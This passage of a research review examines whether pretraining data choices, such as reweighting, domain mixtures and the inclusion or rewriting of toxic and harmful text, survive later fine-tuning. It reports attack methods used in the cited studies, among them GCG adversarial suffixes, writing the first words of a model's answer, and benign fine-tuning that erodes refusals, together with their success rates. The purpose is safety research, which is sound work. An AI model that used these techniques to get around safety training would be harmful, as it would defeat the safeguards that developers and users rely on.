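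Their result for neural networks is weaker. If a network can separate the data and the L2 penalty shrinks towards zero, its margin approaches the same maximum however the training examples are weighted. But networks with the same margin can have different boundaries, so they may still classify new inputs differently.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) considers weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group the model handles worst. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. The paper's simplest proof concerns a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Each update adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. If no training input is a linear combination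 of the others, exactly one solution reachable through these updates fits every example, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero leads to that solution.

They demonstrated this on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a model of 784 parameters. Training with unweighted examples, fixed example weights and changing example weights all led to the same parameters. They also proved that, with squared error, sufficiently wide neural networks end up with nearly identical outputs whether or not the examples are weighted.

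The solution does depend on where training starts, so an earlier tendency can outlast later training. Suppose earlier training leaves a linear model with parameters (0, 3), and a developer then fine-tunes it on the single input (1, 0) with a target of 1. The model ends at (1, 3) whatever weight the example gets. It still gives the input (0, 1) a score of 3, because the fine-tuning example doesn't affect the second parameter.

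Under a logistic loss with a positive label, the second parameter also stays at 3, but the first keeps growing. The score of the input (−1, 1) starts at 3 and eventually becomes negative. The old tendency persists on inputs that have nothing in common with the fine-tuning data, but long enough training can reverse it on inputs that overlap. Overlap is probably the usual case in real networks, which share parameters far more than this classifier does.

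### Bringing the effect back

All of these results hold only when the model fits its training data almost perfectly, and many replies to Byrd and Lipton work by preventing that. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied the group on which a model does worst in each of three datasets. For one dataset, they pasted photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network can do well on average by using the background and still fail on those images.

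They compared ordinary training with fixed extra weight for rare groups, and with group DRO, a method that keeps shifting weight to the group with the highest loss. With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly all the training data. Group DRO then made almost no difference on two of the datasets, although it raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 60.0% to 76.9%. The results were much better when the researchers chose the strength of the L2 penalty and the stopping time to suit each method:

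| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Logical relation between sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

For the image networks, the penalty had to be about a thousand to ten thousand times the usual strength to prevent a perfect fit. On the sentence task, which used BERT, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty didn't. Even then, fixed weights did slightly worse than no weights, apparently because the model concentrated on the rare group at the expense of the others. Average accuracy fell by one to four points in the weighted models.

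Zhai and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why the penalty must be so strong. In wide networks trained on squared error, if the penalised model still reaches a training error below ε, its outputs differ from those of an ordinarily trained model by at most about the square root of ε. They also noted that early stopping had rarely helped much in real applications, so the gains in the table may not be typical.

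Wang and colleagues changed the loss but still fit the training data perfectly. With an exponential tail, a weight of 50 is equivalent to subtracting a fixed 3.9 from an example's margin, which matters less as the margins grow. If the loss instead falls as 1/m, where m is the margin, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 50, which matters just as much when all the margins are large. In the four-point example, the tilt would settle at about 24°.

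They tested such a loss on photos of 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, with a fifth held back for validation, and on a small sample of the celebrity photos. All the networks kept training after they had fit every training example. With weights, the new loss beat the standard loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Weights more extreme than the true importance weights worked even better, as the researchers had predicted from their theory. So a perfect fit alone doesn't make weights useless. The standard loss is also part of the cause, and language models train on it.

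### What this means for language models

In their 2024 survey, Kimura and Hino described the behaviour of importance weighting in large language models as "not yet understood". Both language experiments above used BERT to classify pairs of sentences, which is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens.

The theorem's main premise fails in ordinary pretraining. A model reads most of its text once or a few times, and the same words can have many continuations. Suppose a common opening is followed by "complied" 70 times and by "refused" 30 times. No model can predict every case, so a model minimizes its loss by giving "refused" a probability of 30%. If a developer doubles the weight on the refusals, the best probability becomes 60/130, or 46%, and further training on the same weighted data will not bring it back down. Sagawa and colleagues similarly note that generative models naturally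 face trade-offs between losses. Byrd and Lipton's result is therefore poor evidence that reweighting a pretraining corpus has no effect.

Developers who judge a model by its loss on unseen text are also likely to stop training well before the weights' effect fades. In an image network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs, the error rate on unseen images fell from 12.4% to 8.9% after epoch 50. The loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network became much more confident when it was wrong.

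A small fine-tuning set used for many epochs and a small source repeated dozens of times in pretraining both come closer to the theorem's conditions. So does preference training with DPO, which applies a logistic loss to the difference between two answers. A large model can probably separate a fixed set of preference pairs, and with enough repetition, extra weight on one kind of pair should then matter less. The recipe for Olmo 3 used 150,000 pairs and a tiny learning rate, so it probably stopped far short of that point. The choice of optimiser can also matter. Language-model developers commonly use variants of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and Soudry and colleagues showed that Adam need not reach the same separator as plain gradient descent. Byrd and Lipton still saw the effect of the weights fade with Adam too.

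The maximum-margin account may also help explain why 164 contrary examples were enough to overturn the charter model's preference in the experiment by Baines and colleagues. The other 8,028 examples were ambiguous, so only the contrary ones counted against the charter. When a model fits its data closely, a few such examples can determine the boundary however many ambiguous ones there are. If that happened here, giving the ambiguous examples more weight would not have preserved the model's preference. Repeating the experiment with different weights on the ambiguous examples would test this.

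## Domain mixtures that survive fine-tuning

Developers have to decide how much web text, code, mathematics and other material to put in a corpus before they can test the model trained on it. For a long time they mostly used judgement. For example, the shares of the 22 sources in the Pile, a public corpus, were set by rule of thumb. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly used small models to choose the mixture for large ones, aiming for competence, meaning lower loss and higher test scores. For competence, there is also fairly good evidence that the effects of changing the mixture can outlast fine-tuning.

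### Choosing weights with small models

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, adapted group DRO, the reweighting method from the bird-photo experiments, to sources of text. They first trained a 280-million-parameter reference model on the Pile's default mixture. They then trained a proxy model of the same size on batches drawn equally from every source. At each step, the algorithm computed each source's excess loss, which is how much higher the proxy's loss was than the reference model's, and updated the weights:

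new weight = old weight × exp(excess loss), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

If two sources have equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, one step changes their shares from 50:50 to about 55:45. Subtracting the reference model's loss matters because some text is unpredictable. A list of random serial numbers has a high loss for any model, but its excess loss is close to zero, so it gains little weight.

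Xie and colleagues averaged the domain weights over the whole run, discarded both small models and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the Pile resampled in those proportions. The share of one collection of ordinary web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific preprints fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that a model trained on the default mixture reached in 200,000, and its final accuracy on five tests was 6.5 points higher. Its loss was lower on all 22 sources, even those given less weight. But a 1-billion-parameter proxy increased the share of a different web collection the most, so there may be several good mixtures.

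Regression is now a common alternative. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each, all on different random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. They recorded each model's loss on held-out web text and fitted a formula that predicts this loss from the shares. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

predicted loss = b₀ + b₁ × (share of source 1) + b₂ × (share of source 2) + …

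A version built from decision trees worked better. It makes a million predictions in under ten seconds, so the researchers could score a huge number of candidate mixtures. They averaged the best 100 and trained a large model on the averaged mixture.

This only works if small and large models rank mixtures in the same order. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between their predictions and the results of 64 models with 1 billion parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, the method behind Olmo 3's mixture, found such tiny models less reliable. Models with 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with large ones on 52 tasks, compared with more than 0.89 for models with at least 15 million. Both findings could be right, since loss on web text is probably easier to predict than an average score across mathematics, code and question answering. Chen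 and colleagues also capped how often any source could repeat, because heavy upweighting causes the problems described earlier.

With hundreds of sources, random mixtures tend to stay close to the corpus's natural proportions, so the small models trained on them barely differ. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) avoids this by setting nearly every source to either its maximum share or zero. A plain weighted sum then worked about as well as more complicated formulas, even for 288 sources.

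Marin, an open-source project that trains language models, is a good example of current practice. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team started with 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and documents that contained benchmark answers, and sorted the rest into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. The team then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weight on each bucket.

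On 5 November 2026, the project finished pretraining a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens. The loss curve in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks two changes to the data mixture during the run, so even one model may not have been trained with a single set of source weights.

### What the weights are chosen for

All of these methods need a score that is comparable across mixtures, and training loss isn't, because it depends on the training text. Dial notes that an earlier Marin model's loss can't be compared directly with another's because the earlier model's mixture contained more code, which lowers the loss. Developers therefore use loss on fixed held-out text or performance on benchmarks.

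Neither measures conduct. When Baniecki and colleagues optimised a mixture of 24 web topics for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, their method raised four topics to the maximum: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. That mixture may well be good for HellaSwag, but a developer who wanted a well-behaved assistant would probably want to check the adult content before using it.

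In principle, a developer could use a measure of conduct as the regression's target, but very small models answer most questions at about chance, which leaves the regression little to fit. Loss on written examples of good conduct would give a clearer signal, but it would measure only a surface statistic.

Even gains in competence are not guaranteed. *AIOLI* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that no existing reweighting method consistently beat stratified sampling, which draws fixed shares from each group of data.

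### Adding specialist text from the start

Testing whether a change to the mixture lasts requires training the model further. In March 2026, researchers published a direct test of a method they call specialised pretraining. They used three specialist datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering music (mostly tunes in text notation), chemistry and mathematical proofs. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, taking between 0% and 5% from one of these datasets and the rest from a general corpus. At 5%, a model trained on the whole specialist dataset about 33 times.

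They then fine-tuned each model on the same specialist dataset alone, stopping when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. They tuned the learning rate and placed no limit on the number of passes, so the models without early exposure had every chance to catch up. They didn't quite manage it:

| Subject | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
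|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The last column compares the small models with a 3-billion-parameter model that had the same amount of general pretraining and the same kind of fine-tuning. On proofs, the small model with early exposure outperformed the large one.

The 2% reduction in loss amounts to a large saving in pretraining data. With music in the mixture, about 114 billion pretraining tokens achieved the same loss as 200 billion without it. Early exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 points on a multiple-choice mathematics test and up to 4 points on a music theory test. The researchers used the same held-out text to decide when to stop training and to report the final loss, so the reported losses are slightly too low for all the models, probably by about the same amount.

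Early exposure also reduced forgetting. Replacing up to 5% of the general text with specialist text barely changed the loss on general text at the end of pretraining. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, models pretrained on more chemistry did better on both chemistry and general text.

### Why spreading the data out helps

The researchers attribute these results to regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. During fine-tuning, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about five passes because the models were starting to memorise. During pretraining, they could go through the same text dozens of times without this happening. Specialist documents made up only a small part of each batch, and the general text around them seems to have limited memorisation.

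A model with early exposure also starts fine-tuning with a lower loss on the subject, so it needs less adjustment. Fine-tuning can stop before the model memorises much, and it disturbs less of what the model learned from general text. In the music experiments, when two models had the same loss on the training examples, the one with early exposure had a lower loss on new ones, even at 5%, where it had already been through the dataset 33 times.

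On this account, the early text left the models with less to learn during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used the same dataset as the change to the mixture and so pushed in the same direction, which limits what we can learn about persistence from these experiments. Even so, the gap narrowed during fine-tuning. The models without early exposure started further behind and finished within about 2% of the others, so the persistence ratio was above zero but presumably small. The experiments also measured how well the models predicted music, chemistry or proofs, which can improve without any change in what a model is disposed to do.

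### When early insertion fails

With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, the advantage of early insertion shrank once pretraining reached 120 billion tokens, and could become a disadvantage. Repetition is the likely cause, since a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens means about 67 passes over the smallest dataset.

For the 30-million-token dataset, the researchers got a better result by leaving music out of the first 180 billion tokens and making it 1% of the last 20 billion. This repeats the dataset about seven times, as does one of the early mixtures they tried, a 0.1% share throughout pretraining. The later timing itself therefore seems to have helped, which is in tension with their advice to introduce specialist data as early as possible.

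Too large a share causes similar problems. With 10% music, the loss on new music started rising between 50 and 70 billion tokens. A 5% share did better for longer, but beyond about 240 billion tokens, 2% was best.

Early insertion also helps less when the general corpus already covers the subject. In a separate English-to-Japanese translation experiment, adding translated sentence pairs to pretraining cut the final loss by about 5% when Japanese made up 0.1% of the general text, but by only about 2% when it made up 10%.

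### Replay is not a full substitute

Diluting the fine-tuning data with general text, known as replay, slowed memorising but did not make up for a lack of early exposure during pretraining when the specialised-pretraining team tested it on music. Replay at 10% helped the models without early exposure, but they still did clearly worse than models with early exposure and no replay. Replay at 20% slowed memorising further but did not close the gap either. The researchers leave the reason open. A model without early exposure may still have to learn the subject in a few concentrated passes, however much general text accompanies them.

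Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, give replay more credit. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens from a target subject. Their baseline saved all of the target data for the end of training. They then estimated how many times more target data the baseline would have needed to match other schedules:

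| Target | Replay only | Best schedule, allowing early insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instruction following | 2.06 | 4.80 |

For code, early insertion gave no benefit beyond that of replay. This is surprising because specialised pretraining is supposed to help most with unfamiliar subjects, and code was the target least like the general text. The tiny dataset may explain the discrepancy. The benefits of replay and early insertion also partly overlap, since replay no longer helped when three quarters of the code was already in pretraining.

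### Training on something else afterwards

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, came closer to testing persistence by adding an unrelated third training stage. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on general web text, with anything from no music to one full pass over a music dataset. They then trained each model on music until its loss stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned it on chemistry.

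After the music stage, the models were almost equally good at music, regardless of how much music their pretraining data had contained. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. The persistence ratio isn't useful here because the gap between the models was close to zero before the chemistry stage and grew afterwards. Testing the models only after the music stage would have led to the conclusion that the early data made no difference.

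Extra training on the music data doesn't fully explain this. When Feng and colleagues kept the total at one pass over that data but moved part of it into pretraining, the models did worse right after the music stage but better after the chemistry stage.

The theoretical explanation uses a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two parameters, u × v. Gradient descent changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u, so if both are zero, the feature never grows. Pretraining on general text alone leaves the features that only music needs at zero. The music stage can then only adjust features shared with other subjects, and later training on chemistry overwrites them. Including a little music in pretraining moves the music-only features away from zero, and training on chemistry produces no gradient that would change them. Features in real networks are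 rarely at exactly zero or used by exactly one subject, so the protection is presumably partial.

Some supporting evidence comes from a larger model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant version of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on chemistry and measured how much worse it became on its earlier instruction data. Among examples that the assistant had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot about four times less on those that were already familiar to the base model. This is only a correlation, since the researchers could not vary the base model's pretraining data.

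In the 135-million-parameter models, early exposure improved retention in all four combinations of subjects tested. At 1 billion parameters, early exposure to one instruction-following dataset did not noticeably improve how much the model retained at a given level of performance on the new subject, but early exposure to a newer dataset that included chat, code and safety examples did. Following instructions is the closest thing to conduct in these experiments, so the lack of improvement with the first dataset is a reason for caution.

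Training on chemistry also does not penalize a model for being good at music, so any forgetting of music is a side effect. Training that opposes the earlier data would be a harder test. Feng and colleagues did not try preference training or reinforcement learning.

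## Toxic and harmful text: removing it, keeping it or rewriting it

Many developers remove insults and criminal advice from the corpus so that a model won't insult people or help with crimes, just as they add chemistry to make it good at chemistry. But in several experiments published since 2025, models trained on some harmful text, or on rewritten versions of it, were easier to make safe than models trained on none. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and it is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others.

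### Early attempts

Research on toxicity usually relies on automatic classifiers. Perspective API, a widely used one, estimates the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Such classifiers make systematic mistakes, such as a tendency to overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority identity.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, continued the pretraining of a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 150,000 web documents. They then sampled 25 continuations for each of 100,000 sentence openings and counted the openings that led to at least one toxic continuation:

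| Further pretraining | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| Non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| Toxic text | 77% | 96% |
| Text with toxicity labels, then a "non-toxic" label in the prompt | 44% | 84% |

The choice of training text clearly affected how toxic the output was, but so did the opening. Even after extra training on non-toxic text, the model produced something toxic for most of the toxic openings. The mixture formula predicts this, because a toxic opening can outweigh a change in the corpus's proportions.

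Labels barely helped in that experiment, but they worked much better in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which used them throughout pretraining. In this method, called conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence in the corpus. The developer puts a "good" marker before each sentence that passes a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model then trains on the marked text with the usual next-token loss, and users start their prompts with the "good" marker.

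Suppose 5% of the sentences that follow a certain opening are abusive. An ordinary model learns to write an abusive sentence there 5% of the time. A conditional model learns that abuse almost never follows the "good" marker and nearly always follows the "bad" one. It still learns grammar and facts from the abusive sentences, which a filter would have removed. But it also learns how to be abusive, and would presumably write abuse for a user who supplied the "bad" marker.

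Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks they tried, it reduced general ability the most.

They also tested reweighting, multiplying each sentence's loss by exp(R/β), where R is minus the sentence's probability of being toxic and β sets the strength. With β = 1, a sentence that is certain to be toxic still counts 37% as much as a harmless one. This reduced toxicity only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. The small reduction in toxicity fits the theory for well-specified models, in which giving toxic sentences less weight does little to change the model's predictions in contexts where such sentences are normal.

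Korbak and colleagues tested whether later training could achieve the same thing by training models normally for half or nine-tenths of the run and using conditional training for the rest. Neither schedule matched the results of conditional training throughout. On another task, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, models produced 0.0013 violations per character with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when it covered the second half, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Starting conditional training later also meant training on less marked text, so the amount of feedback may explain some of the difference.

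This doesn't show whether low toxicity persists after feedback stops, because every run that used feedback kept using it to the end. Korbak and colleagues later fine-tuned their models on language-understanding tasks, and the conditional models did about as well as ordinary ones. But they measured only accuracy on those tasks, not whether toxicity stayed low.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to pretraining data instead of filtering it out. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that no model would do worse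 simply because it was trained on less clean text.

As one would expect, the base models became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%. The surprise came when the researchers tried to detoxify them. These are average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of statements about 13 demographic groups from a dataset called Toxigen:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
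| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

DPO reversed the ranking of the two models. The 4chan model was 8 points worse than the other before DPO and 11 points better afterward, a persistence ratio of about −1.4. Anyone comparing only the base models would have chosen the wrong corpus. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about misaligned AI likewise left the post-trained model better behaved.

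Steering changes the model's internal activations while it generates text. The researchers first train a probe, a linear classifier, on the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The probe learns to distinguish toxic text from harmless text, which gives a direction that corresponds roughly to toxicity. At each generation step, the researchers then shift the activations of the 30 selected heads in the opposite direction.

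Li and colleagues suggest that this works better after toxic pretraining because the model represents toxicity more separately from other features. A network has to store far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. If toxicity has a similarity of 0.8 with medical language, pushing one unit away from toxicity also pushes 0.8 units away from medical language. With a similarity of 0.3, it pushes only 0.3 units away.

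The researchers first tested the idea in a tiny network that had to store 12 features in four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, but this fell towards the average for the other features as they added examples of that group. In the Olmo models, probes for toxicity were more accurate after training with 25% 4chan text than after training on C4 alone. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more heads had unusually accurate probes, and steering uses those heads. The model trained on C4 alone evidently already had a usable representation of toxicity.

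The benefit also depends on the test. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, which cuts the probability it gives to a typical correct token by almost half. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, because their losses are nearly equal (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers trained their steering probes on Toxigen text, which may explain some of this difference. DPO doesn't use those probes, and it cut the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts to 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the clean model.

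Adding more 4chan text stopped helping at around 10%. Beyond that point, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model. After DPO, the scores were about the same at 10% and 15% and worse at 20%. Li and colleagues don't derive this threshold from theory, and they advise developers to find their own. A plausible explanation is that each addition improves the model's representation of toxicity less, while its tendency to write toxic text keeps growing.

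They also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for text that, when added to the end of a request, makes the model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could well be due to chance.

Li and colleagues did not test benign fine-tuning, which is a more important gap for the question of persistence. DPO may have only suppressed the 4chan model's toxic tendencies, which were stronger than the clean model's to begin with. If a customer's fine-tuning on mathematics undid that suppression, the 4chan model could end up more toxic than the clean one. Steering is even less permanent, since anyone who runs the model without it gets the original behaviour.

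### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did test benign fine-tuning. They started with a corpus that included FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and gave each web document a harm score from 0 to 5. They then used the harmful documents in four ways:

- **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrote harmful passages with context and warnings. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child and talks about racism.
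- **Refusals.** Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why.
- **Moral education.** A language model turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request.
- **Harm tags.** The researchers inserted a special token at random into unsafe text, at 5% of the positions, and never into safe text.

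Among 1.7-billion-parameter base models, attack success (the share of harmful prompts with which a model complied) was 44% with ordinary pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining. After instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, on data that included refusals, attack success was close to zero for all the models.

The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no connection to safety:

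| Pretraining data | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with harm tags | about 8% |

Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern with music, where models looked alike after one stage of fine-tuning and differed after the next. Here, a company that tested its assistant only after instruction tuning would wrongly conclude that the pretraining data made no difference, and its customers would later see the difference. The effect clearly lasted through two later stages, but a persistence ratio would be misleading because the base models took a different test, in which they completed harmful statements.

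The second row attracted attention because training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues argue that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The difference is five points, though, and the text additions in the remaining rows had a much larger combined effect. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it added the least of the three, at 5.1 points, against 10.2 for rephrasing and 8.5 for refusals. These gains may depend on the order of the additions, since each was made on top of the previous ones.

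The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test. A model trained on them has practised declining harmful requests, which is exactly what the test measures, although the researchers varied the speakers' names to make the dialogues less uniform. Some of the improvement could therefore be imitation that training on GSM8K happened to leave intact. The rephrased text is better evidence of a broader effect, because most of it contains no refusals.

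Maini and colleagues also compared adding harm tags during pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning. After training on GSM8K, attack success was about 8% with early tags and about 30% with late ones, and they conclude that the tags must come early. However, the 8% model also seems to have been pretrained on all the rephrased text, refusals and moral education, while the 30% model had ordinary pretraining. The corresponding untagged models were at 20.0% and 38.8%, so early tags lowered attack success by about 12 points and late tags by about 9, which is a much weaker case for putting the tags in pretraining.

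The tags are useful mainly during generation. In ordinary decoding, the model draws each token from those to which it assigns the highest probability. Maini and colleagues' alternative, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step, it computes the probability that each candidate's next token would be a harm tag, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 30%, 20%, 2% and 1%, it drops the first two even if they are the most likely continuations. It always discards half, so if every candidate is harmful, it can only choose among the less harmful ones.

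### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reused this data to study timing. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three switched from safe text alone to the mixture with rephrased text, refusals and other interventions, one at the start, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%. The fourth was trained on safe text throughout. All four then had the same instruction tuning and one pass over GSM8K.

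The starting points with the lowest attack success were:

| Stage | Ordinary decoding | Tag-guided decoding (SafeBeam) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |

Under ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text had the highest attack success of all.

The two columns differ because the decoding methods rely on different things the model has learned. SafeBeam discards candidates according to the tag the model predicts, so it depends on the model recognising harm accurately. Models trained with tags from the start get the most practice at this, and the probes that Sam and colleagues trained to separate safe from unsafe documents worked best on them. Ordinary decoding ignores the tag prediction, so a model may recognise that a continuation is harmful and still write it.

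The reason a delay helps under ordinary decoding is less clear. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from training on general text before the interventions begin. Another possible explanation is that the tagged data include the original harmful passages, so the model that starts at 0% has had the most training in producing them. Ordinary decoding, unlike SafeBeam, can't use the tags to avoid such passages. This would resemble the result of Li and colleagues, whose 4chan models were worse until they were steered.

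The safe-only model's poor result can be explained fairly simply by what its corpus lacks. The test for base models supplies the beginning of a harmful passage for the model to continue. The other models were trained on passages in which a dangerous topic leads to a warning or a refusal, so they assign some probability to a safe continuation. In terms of the mixture formula, hardly any source in the safe-only model's corpus could have produced the opening, so the model follows the general pattern that text continues as it began.

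The timing results are harder to interpret than they look in the table. The models read the modified mixture for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens, so an earlier start always meant a larger dose. With SafeBeam, the earliest start was best, which dose alone could explain. Under ordinary decoding, the model with the most safety data did not come first, so dose can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers' error bands reflect only repeated sampling of answers, and a second pretraining run with the same schedule might have changed the order.

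The GSM8K result matters most for persistence, but Sam and colleagues' account of it is not entirely consistent. They rank a start at about 20% first, yet they group it with 60% as the most robust in one place and with 0% in another. If the 60% model did well before GSM8K and poorly afterwards, that would be decent evidence that late interventions wear off sooner. If it stayed near the top, the case for starting early would depend mostly on SafeBeam.

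Even with SafeBeam, a later start sometimes worked better. Under the GCG attack, the models that began the interventions at 20% or 60% resisted better than the one that began at 0%. With ordinary decoding, the starting point did not noticeably affect resistance to this attack.

### Does a model need to know about harm to avoid it?

These experiments support the argument that a model has to recognise something to avoid it. Preference training, steering and SafeBeam all depend on some difference in how the model internally represents harmful and harmless text. If the corpus contains almost no harmful text, that difference is less clear, and the methods either work badly or damage the model's other abilities.

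The experiment by Li and colleagues is the most direct evidence, because they added only toxic text before applying the same DPO. But 4chan posts differ from web pages in more than toxicity. They are also short, informal and conversational, and any of these properties might make a model respond better to preference training. Adding the same amount of polite forum text to a comparison model's pretraining data would help to settle whether toxicity itself is responsible.

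In the other two experiments, the safe-only models were trained without harmful text, but also without refusals, warnings or moral lessons. They could have done badly because they had no concept of harm or because their training data had no examples of how to respond to it. A better test would train two models on the same refusals but include the harmful originals in only one model's data. If both did equally well, developers would not need to include the originals.

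The papers by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues are also not independent replications, because they share several authors, the same rewritten datasets, the same 1.7-billion-parameter architecture and largely the same corpus. "Safe only" is a relative term, since FineWeb-Edu is already a selection of educational pages and the later instruction tuning includes harmful requests with refusals. Larger models would probably learn what harm is from far fewer examples, so adding more might help less. They might also get better at reconstructing what a filter removed. None of these experiments is large enough to show which effect would be stronger.

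Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, avoided some of these problems by inventing a world in which they controlled every fact. It contains imaginary drugs with good and bad effects. The model may tell a user what a drug does, even if the answer is heart failure, but it must not answer when asked which drug would cause heart failure. The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world, then tried to break them by writing the first words of their answers for them or by benign fine-tuning.

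| Pretraining text | Success after writing the first words | Success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Forbidden answers rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mention of bad effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Forbidden answers removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first row shows how a model can learn something harmful from harmless documents. The model is trained on the permitted statement that drug B leads to heart failure, and on many sentences of the form "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A", which teach it to go from an effect back to a drug. Combining the two gives it the forbidden answer, which no document contained.

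The third row shows that a model does not always need to know about harm. These models were trained on no text about bad effects, and it was almost impossible to get harmful answers from them because they had none to give. But this training also cut their accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%.

Rewriting did worse than removal here, whereas Maini and colleagues found that adding rewritten text helped. The difference is probably due to the kind of harm. An insult is harmful because of how it treats someone, and rewriting can change that, as when a parent explains a racist postcard. But if the harm lies in knowing which drug stops a heart, text that adds a warning still names the drug.

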